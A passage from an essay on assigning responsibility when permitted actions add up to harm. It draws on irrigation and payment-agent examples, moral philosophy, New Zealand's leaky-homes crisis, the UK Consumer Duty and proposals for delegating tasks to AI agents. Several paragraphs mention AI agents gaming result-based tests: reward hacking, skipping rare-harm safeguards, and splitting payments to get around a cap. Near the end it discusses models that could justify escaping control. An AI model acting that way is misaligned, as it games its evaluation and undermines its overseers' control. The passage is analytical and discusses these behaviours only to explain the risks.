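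The numbers would also be the same if one farm's permit had expired, even though only that farm would have broken a documented limit. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that they left out how far each agent departed from legal norms, which a court may consider. So a share of 1/10 is not evidence of fault, and the compliance defence doesn't change it.

Suppose a farm could see the gauge, saw nine pumps running, and switched on the tenth. Its Shapley share is still 1/10. Its blame is 1/3 under one measure and zero under the other, the same as for any farm that expected the other nine to be running. But it could also have phoned the district, and no formula includes that option unless someone has listed phoning as one of the farm's possible actions.

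The district's decision to issue ten permits for a river that could support only seven pumps is missing for the same reason. If it were included as an action, it would be decisive, because seven permits would have kept the village supplied. Much of the answer therefore depends on who draws up the list of parties and actions.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a method that would allow for such differences. It would record a number between 0 and 1 for each party, each harm and each dimension of responsibility, and weight the dimensions by importance. The district's duty could have its own entry. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and a farm and the district would choose very different ones.

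*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) assigns responsibility, without using numbers, to whoever received a request and was free to refuse it. If the farms' software had to ask the district for permission each morning, this rule would hold the district responsible for accepting ten requests. In the original example nobody has to ask, so responsibility returns to the ten farms, each of which made its own choice.

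All these methods also need reliable records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that when several AI agents jointly produce an outcome, an investigator has to reconstruct how they interacted, because one chain of instructions isn't enough. A single farm's log shows only one pump starting, so nobody could work out k from it.

### Harm that depends on chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, May 2026) extends the Shapley value to agents whose actions have uncertain results. In one example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction, where they can crash only if both keep going. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, car A would still have slid through with probability 0.2 and car B with probability 0.6.

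| Who brakes | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only A | 0.2 |
| Only B | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.12 |

Car A's share is the amount its failure to brake adds to the risk, averaged over the case where B brakes and the case where B doesn't: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. Car B's share, calculated the same way, is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. A's share is larger because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, and the other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained even if both cars had braked.

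This is close to what Friedman's proposal needs, since it holds each party responsible only for the risk it added. But it rests on strong assumptions. Mu and Najib work out a group's contribution by assuming that everyone outside the group would have done their best to prevent the harm. In the pump example, this means assessing each farm's choice as if its neighbours had left their crops unwatered. Each farm's share is again 1/10.

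The model also requires each agent's choice to depend only on the current state of the system, not on its history. The payment agent fits this model only if the state includes a running total of what it has paid. And someone has to know the probabilities, which is easier for brakes on snow than for 400 firms deciding whether to withdraw their money.

Mu and Najib suggest that agents could subtract their share of responsibility from their reward when choosing what to do, though they don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility. The example of the agent that waited for its partner is a reason to test such a penalty carefully before using it.

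### Can a farm be at fault if its pump changed nothing?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case of this kind, the Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the current in machines attached to a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

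His principle applies to people who know the facts and believe that enough others will join in. Under this principle, a farm that expected all nine others to pump acted wrongly, at least if it could have done without the water, but a farm with no reason to expect the others to pump did nothing wrong.

Kagan (2011), responding to Parfit's chapter, tried to show that ordinary reasoning about consequences is enough. An agent usually doesn't know whether its action will trigger the harm, so it should multiply the harm by the chance that it will. If a farm thinks each neighbour has a 50% chance of pumping, its own pumping has a 7% chance of being decisive, and so an expected harm of about $700. If running the pump is worth only $300 to the farm, the farm should leave the pump off.

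If a farm thinks the number of other pumps is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, it has a 10% chance of being decisive. Its expected harm is then $1,000, the same as its Shapley share. The two figures match because the random order used to calculate the Shapley share also puts each farm in every position equally often.

Kagan's argument also excuses a farm that had no reason to expect the others to pump, since it saw no chance of being decisive. Unfortunately, it also excuses farms that are sure all ten pumps will run, as they may be in a heatwave, because each then has an expected harm of zero. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against relying on expected consequences in such cases, partly because supply chains often have buffers, so a person can be fairly confident that one more purchase won't trigger anything.

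The philosopher Julia Nefsky describes the general problem in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). If enough people made a certain choice, they could avoid or reduce serious harm, but one person's choice doesn't seem to matter. In her 2011 reply to Kagan, she objected to his assumption that at least one press of the button must cause a noticeable change. A series of tiny increases may contain no such point, just as no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap.

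*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending Kagan's side, replies that the expected harm is much the same whether many of the contributions each do a little harm or a few of them trigger a lot.

Nefsky's objection doesn't affect the pumps, because the river has a sharp limit at eight. It matters more for harms that grow gradually, such as traffic congestion. For the pumps, the difficulty is a farm that is certain what the others will do. Another post on the same blog, *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), takes the hard line that if others are determined to cause the harm whatever one does, abstaining is pointless and the fault lies with them. That argument works for one decent farm among nine reckless ones but not for all ten at once, because each would be blaming nine farms that had reasoned the same way. The post treats cases where everyone acts rightly and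 the group still does harm as the real problem.

Parfit's answer seems the best of these for the farm that knew. For the farm that didn't know, Parfit and Kagan agree, and Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame gives the same result. The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value are positive for that farm only because they measure contribution regardless of what it knew.

### When nobody is responsible

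Some researchers use a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. No farm could have guaranteed that, so by this test nobody is responsible for the dry village. Philosophers call this a responsibility void, meaning a responsibility gap that comes from how a group's actions combine rather than from a machine that learns.

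Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, show that having agents act in turn can sometimes close the responsibility gap, because a later agent knows what the earlier ones did. Acting in turn doesn't help here, because if the eighth farm sees seven pumps running and holds back, the ninth and tenth can still start theirs. By the time they do, the damage is either already done or beyond their control.

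The test gives odd results in some cases. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry that can't stop in time runs into him. Under the test, only the driver who braked is responsible, because he could have prevented the collision by driving on and the lorry driver couldn't have prevented it. Under Mobileye's rules for driverless cars, the lorry driver would be at fault for following too closely. The model leaves out the lorry driver's earlier choice of following distance, just as the district's choice of ten permits was left out.

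Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees find fewer voids because they use the NESS test for causation and ask whether a person could have avoided contributing to the harm, which is much easier than preventing it. Every farm could have left its pump off, so on their account a farm that foresaw the harm can be responsible for its part in it, even though it could not have saved the village. They accept that voids can still occur, for example when none of a group's members could have known what their actions would lead to.

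Designing a system without responsibility voids restricts how it can make decisions. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a system has no voids only if every possible sequence of decisions includes a moment when one agent could settle the outcome either way. They also report a result by Braham and van Hees that, for certain committee votes, a voting procedure without voids must either have a dictator or split responsibility so that different members answer for different aspects of the decision. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao show that agents can avoid shared responsibility only by leaving the decision to one of them.

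The irrigation district could be that agent. If it acts after the farms and has the switch, it can decide whether the village has water whenever eight or more pumps are running. It is then responsible if the taps go dry. Handing the decision to someone else wouldn't change this. Naumov and Tao give the example of a dean who passes an unpopular decision to a committee of three. No member can settle the vote alone, so the dean, who could have decided, remains responsible.

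Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible only if it had the power to prevent the harm and also knew which action would prevent it. A person drawing straws always has a winning choice available, but nobody would blame him for picking the wrong one, since he can't tell the straws apart. Likewise, a district would be responsible only if it had both a switch and a gauge that showed on which days to use it.

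## Judging results instead of compliance: two regulatory trials and the proposals for AI

The irrigation district's permits limited how each farm used its pump. The district could instead have set an outcome standard, which requires a result, such as enough water for the village every day, and lets the farms decide how to achieve it. Outcome standards look attractive when permitted actions add up to harm, because a valid permit would not excuse the farms if the village ran out of water. New Zealand tried outcome standards for house building in the 1990s, and the UK has applied a version of them to financial firms since 2023.

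### What a regulator has to measure

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. The table shows how each kind might apply to a factory that cooks chicken.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the regulator must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on means | Cook every batch to 75°C | Whether the factory took the step, and whether the step works in factories like it |
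| Outcome standard | No live salmonella in packed chicken | The result, or something that closely tracks it |
| Duty to manage risk | Find where contamination could occur, set limits there, and correct any failure | Whether the plan is sound and the factory follows it |

Rules that prescribe methods work best when firms are alike and change slowly, because one good method suits them all. Outcome standards work only if a regulator can measure results at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for a duty to manage risk is strongest where firms differ and results are hard to measure. American meat inspectors, for instance, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify its own hazards and decide how to control them.

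A plan can still be useless if no one carries it out. Massachusetts, for example, requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plan. Even so, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite studies in which toxic pollution fell in states with planning laws and food-borne illness fell after the new food safety rules.

The wording of an outcome standard matters too. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, compare two rules for plants beside a railway. Under the first, plants must not become a fire hazard or block the view. Under the second, they must stay at least three feet from the track. The first rule states the purpose, but the railway and the inspector may disagree about what counts as a hazard or a blocked view. The second is clear, but a tall bush four feet away could still block the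 view.

Rare disasters are harder still to regulate by results, because a regulator can measure the smoke from a chimney every day but has to predict the chance of a reactor meltdown, often from a model that the firm supplies. Measurable results can also mislead. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concluded that outcome standards work only when regulators can be sure of firms' actual performance.

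The company with the payment agent faces a small version of this problem. It could forbid fraud losses above $20,000 a day, but it would not know its losses until it discovered the fraud. A daily cap on payments is easier to enforce because the company can add up its payments immediately.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand's performance-based building code came into force on 1 January 1993, replacing rules that prescribed how to build. According to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to make the economy perform better by encouraging innovation and efficiency in building. The code required walls to keep out moisture, for example, but builders could follow an officially approved design or propose their own.

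An architect writing in Building Today recalls that the official designs for outside walls gave only nominal coverage to three types of cladding (the outer layer of a wall) and no useful coverage to windows. Officials had assumed that architects would design their own solutions.

Several changes then combined badly. The NZ Herald lists untreated timber frames, claddings that had been accredited abroad but did not suit New Zealand's wet weather, builders who didn't know the new materials, and weak oversight by councils. A typical failure had three steps:

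1. Rain got in through a crack or a badly sealed joint.
2. The cladding was fixed directly to the frame, with no gap behind it, so the water could not drain away.
3. The timber had no preservative in it, so it rotted.

A drained wall would have coped with some leaks, and treated timber would have rotted more slowly, so in that respect the damage resembles combined harm. But the architect in Building Today insists that "not one leaky building complied" with the code, and it is hard to see how a house that let in the rain could have. So this was not harm within every documented limit. The homes leaked even though the outcome standard had, at least on paper, removed the compliance defence.

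One reason is that nobody could measure the result when a house was approved. Council inspectors saw the house when it was new and dry, but rot inside a wall can take years to show, so they had to predict how an unfamiliar wall would perform. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities ran the system separately, with weak arrangements for sharing what they learned, and that neither insurance nor lawsuits priced the risk properly. The political scientist Peter May, who analysed the crisis in 2003, treated it as a failure of accountability, in which the new system gave builders more freedom without making them answerable enough for how they used it.

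The other reason is that many of those responsible could not pay. Developers often set up a company for a single project and wound it up afterwards. Under joint and several liability, owners could recover the full amount from any remaining defendant, usually the council. North Shore City Council tried to pass on some of its costs to the national building regulator, alleging that the regulator had been negligent in finding the council's inspection process satisfactory in 1995. The council lost in the Supreme Court in 2012, according to Mondaq's *The BIA and leaky buildings* (2012). Under a rescue scheme that began in 2011, the government offered to pay a quarter of the agreed repair costs, and participating councils offered another quarter for homes they had approved, so even owners who got help paid about half.

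*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the total liability. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, by the economist Brian Easton, calls this the lowest of the current estimates, at about 6% of a year's GDP. The highest is NZ$33 billion, based on 110,000 homes at an average of $300,000 each. Neither figure includes the owners' health costs.

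In 2004, New Zealand replaced the system with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as still performance-based "but more conservative". The new system kept the required result but tightened the controls around it. The episode is strong evidence against relying on a required result without early checks or defendants who can pay, but weaker evidence against outcome standards in general. It also shows the value of rules that prescribe methods, since a requirement to treat the timber would have limited the damage whoever was at fault for the leak.

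### The UK's Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, introduced the Consumer Duty on 31 July 2023 and a year later extended it to products no longer on sale. It requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026) describes the Duty as going "beyond compliance checklists".

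FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) lists four things firms have to monitor: whether products suit the customers they are meant for, whether the price is fair for what customers get, whether customers understand what they are buying, and whether they get help when they need it. FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* explains that each firm must report the results to its board, along with any action needed in response. An insurer, for example, has to find out whether customers with valid claims were paid, not just whether its staff followed the claims procedure.

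The Duty is therefore a mixture. It sets loosely worded outcomes, adds a duty to manage risk, and leaves many detailed rules in place.

An FCA review of 56 firms, published in July 2026, found that some still struggle to monitor outcomes. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026), some had not clearly defined good and poor outcomes or explained the thresholds between them. Panayi reports in *FCA's Consumer Duty review finds weak focus on customer outcomes* that some relied on high-level monitoring with no clear way to find, explain or act on poor outcomes. Such a firm can produce its annual board report without learning much about its customers.

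Some evidence suggests that customers have gained. The FCA estimates that its fair-value rules save people who pay for insurance monthly about £157 million a year. After it reviewed how insurers valued vehicles, about 270,000 motorists were due to receive £200 million, or roughly £740 each. But these are the FCA's own figures, and it attributes the motorists' payments to the Duty "or rules that work alongside it", so the Duty may not be the only cause.

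Formal enforcement has been slow. The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026) reports that the first investigation opened in August 2024 and 11 were open by July 2026. One concerns whether a travel insurance firm "hollowed out" a policy by reducing its features. This could be a case of accumulation, since a policy may still be worth buying after losing one benefit but not after losing ten.

The FCA more often steps in without an investigation. It did so 382 times in the last financial year, though not always because of the Duty. One fund manager could not show that it was giving investors fair value, so the FCA got the firm to agree to stop accepting new investors and taking fees from its funds. The FCA did not have to prove how much anyone had lost before it acted. The firm is now in liquidation.

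Written permission is not much protection either. Montgomery (2026), in *The not-so-fine print*, describes a financial adviser who tried to charge a customer £800 for time spent handling a complaint. The contract allowed the charge, but the FCA considered the term inconsistent with the Duty, and unfair because it could put people off complaining.

When several firms make a product together, the Duty faces the problem of many hands. The FCA has proposed naming a "primary" manufacturer to carry most of the burden, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View+* (2026). The proposal resembles Thompson's idea of naming an overseer in advance. Final rules are due in early 2027.

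Lawyers have also warned against relying too heavily on the Duty. Law360's *FCA's Mortgage Rules Revamp Could Boost Misselling Risk* reports their concern that a planned rewrite of the mortgage rules within the Duty's framework could lead home buyers to make poor decisions.

### Giving AI agents only tasks with checkable results

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose an outcome standard for AI agents. Under their proposal, whoever delegates a task should first decide how to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should split the task into smaller ones until each result can be verified.

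"Deal with this month's invoices" fails this requirement. A company could split the task into matching each invoice to an order, confirming that the goods arrived, and deciding whether an unknown supplier is genuine. Software can check the first two against the company's records, but the third may need a person. If the payment agent's owner had split the task this way, the forged invoices would have failed at the first step, because no orders matched them.

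Huang draws a stricter conclusion from the proposal, that someone who can't formally specify the expected outcome has given the agent a licence instead of a task. By this standard, most open-ended uses of agents are licences, and whoever grants one has weaker grounds to complain about the outcome.

The drawback is that many useful tasks have no quick test. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do well at programming partly because software errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and nobody can check whether a long-term plan was the best one. A company that followed the proposal strictly would get little help with either. Tomašev and colleagues partly allow for this. They would let outside experts judge subjective work, and would monitor the process as well as the result when a task is long or critical.

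Researchers already test some agents by results. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes AppWorld, a benchmark that checks the state of the applications after an agent finishes, to see whether it completed the task and whether it made changes it should not have made. For example, if an agent asked to move a meeting also deletes the next one, the benchmark can detect the deletion. SABER, the test of coding agents, also examined the final state of each project.

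The final state doesn't show everything an agent did. An agent might read a colleague's medical file to find out when she is free and still leave a perfect calendar. Tests therefore have to cover each step as well as the final state.

Tomašev and colleagues also want organisations to write their permissions as code, so that they can check the combined effect before switching anything on. Suppose a company can afford to lose $20,000 in a day and has ten agents, each with permission to spend $5,000. Each permission looks safe, but together they allow $50,000. A program with the full list of permissions can quickly detect this. It could not have done so for the 400 depositors, whose permissions came from 400 different firms. They also propose automatic cut-offs, similar to trading pauses, that cancel an agent's permissions when it behaves abnormally.

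For losses that still occur, they suggest a chain of liability. If a user's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, and the third makes a mistake, the user claims from the second agent's owner, who claims from the third's. The chain fails if one of the owners has no money, as happened with New Zealand's developers. Tomašev and colleagues would have agents put up a financial stake before starting work. That helps if the stake is large enough to cover the harm, but nobody may know in advance how large a combined harm will be.

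### What the model itself should do about rules

Two documents from 2026 address how the model itself should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

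No rule prohibited the payment agent from paying the 400 invoices, so a ban on working around rules would not have stopped it. A model that understood the cap as a way to limit losses might have noticed the total and asked someone. But a model that reasons about a rule's purpose may also justify working around the rule, which Microsoft's approach forbids. For example, it might split a genuine $3,000 bill into three payments because the company clearly wants its bills paid.

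The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Anthropic ranks helpfulness below safety, which it defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight, and Microsoft ranks human control above finishing the task. Neither company wants its models to use a good result to justify escaping control.

### Luck

Suppose two firms run payment agents for their clients, with no daily cap on payments and nobody monitoring them. Fraudsters target one firm and its clients lose $400,000, while the other firm, which is just as careless, has no losses. A regulator who looks only at results would punish the first firm and perhaps praise the second. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in the 1970s.

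An economist might reply that the incentives are still right. If the chance of such a fraud is 5% a year, each firm will pay an average of 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000 a year. A daily cap that costs $5,000 a year to run is worth buying if it prevents most of that loss, and both firms have the same reason to buy it because neither knows in advance whether it will have to pay.

This works only if the firm can pay. If the firm has assets of $40,000, its expected cost is at most 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000, so it saves money by leaving out the cap. A developer who plans to wind up the company when the last house is sold is in roughly the same position.

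The reply also doesn't address the unfairness of treating two equally blameworthy firms differently. A duty to manage risk is fairer because a regulator can act against the lucky firm too. The FCA, for example, did not have to wait for a measured loss before it restricted the fund manager.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who decided in advance, 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify the cost. Of those told that the city had gone without the precaution and then flooded, 57% found the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

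This is a serious problem for any test of what a firm "should have foreseen". After the fund's collapse, 400 withdrawal levels in a row would look like an obvious danger, even though a firm choosing its own level could not see them.

The best protection is for a company to record early which results it expects, which it would consider bad and how likely it thinks they are. A court can then compare the company's decisions with what it knew at the time. Tomašev and colleagues' requirement to settle the test before assigning the task would produce such a record. The Consumer Duty's monitoring would too, at least in firms that define poor outcomes in advance. A company could still write a flattering forecast, so somebody has to compare it with what similar companies expected.

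### Rules that look useless until they are needed

An agent judged on results has a reason to skip any rule that slows it down. Suppose a company requires a second check on every new supplier, and skipping the check causes a loss one time in 100. An agent that always skips it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of getting through 20 test runs without a loss. The test would then reward it for being fast. A test of results is most likely to undervalue rules against rare harms, which are often the rules that matter most.

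Developers also know that AI systems sometimes score well in ways that defeat the purpose of the score, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent scored on the number of complaints, for example, can reduce them by solving customers' problems or by making the complaint form hard to find.

### Adding results to the rules

The natural answer to these objections is to keep the rules and add responsibility for results, judged by what the party could reasonably have foreseen. A firm that took reasonable care but was unlucky would not be to blame. A reckless firm could not use its compliance as a defense, and an agent would get no credit for a good result it reached by breaking a rule.

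This works well for the payment agent, whose owner could have counted the total, and for the fund, whose operator could see how much cash was left.

Foreseeability can reward ignorance, because a firm that never tests its agents together learns nothing that a court could use against it. If the firm already had a duty to look for dangers, a court can more easily find that it should have known about them. Coglianese and Crum's case for management duties is strongest on this point. They think AI outputs are often too varied for an outside regulator to specify or monitor, so the firm must search for dangers itself and let others inspect its work. They would still allow fixed rules for well-understood risks, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

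Vague duties also raise the same complaint about fair notice as in the electricity cases. A small firm may reasonably prefer to be told what to do. Aggregate limits help, since "no more than $20,000 a day" is as clear as any rule on single payments, but they work only if someone has thought of the right total.

Judging by foreseeability also leaves the victims of an unforeseeable loss to bear it themselves, unless they are insured or someone has already paid into a compensation fund.
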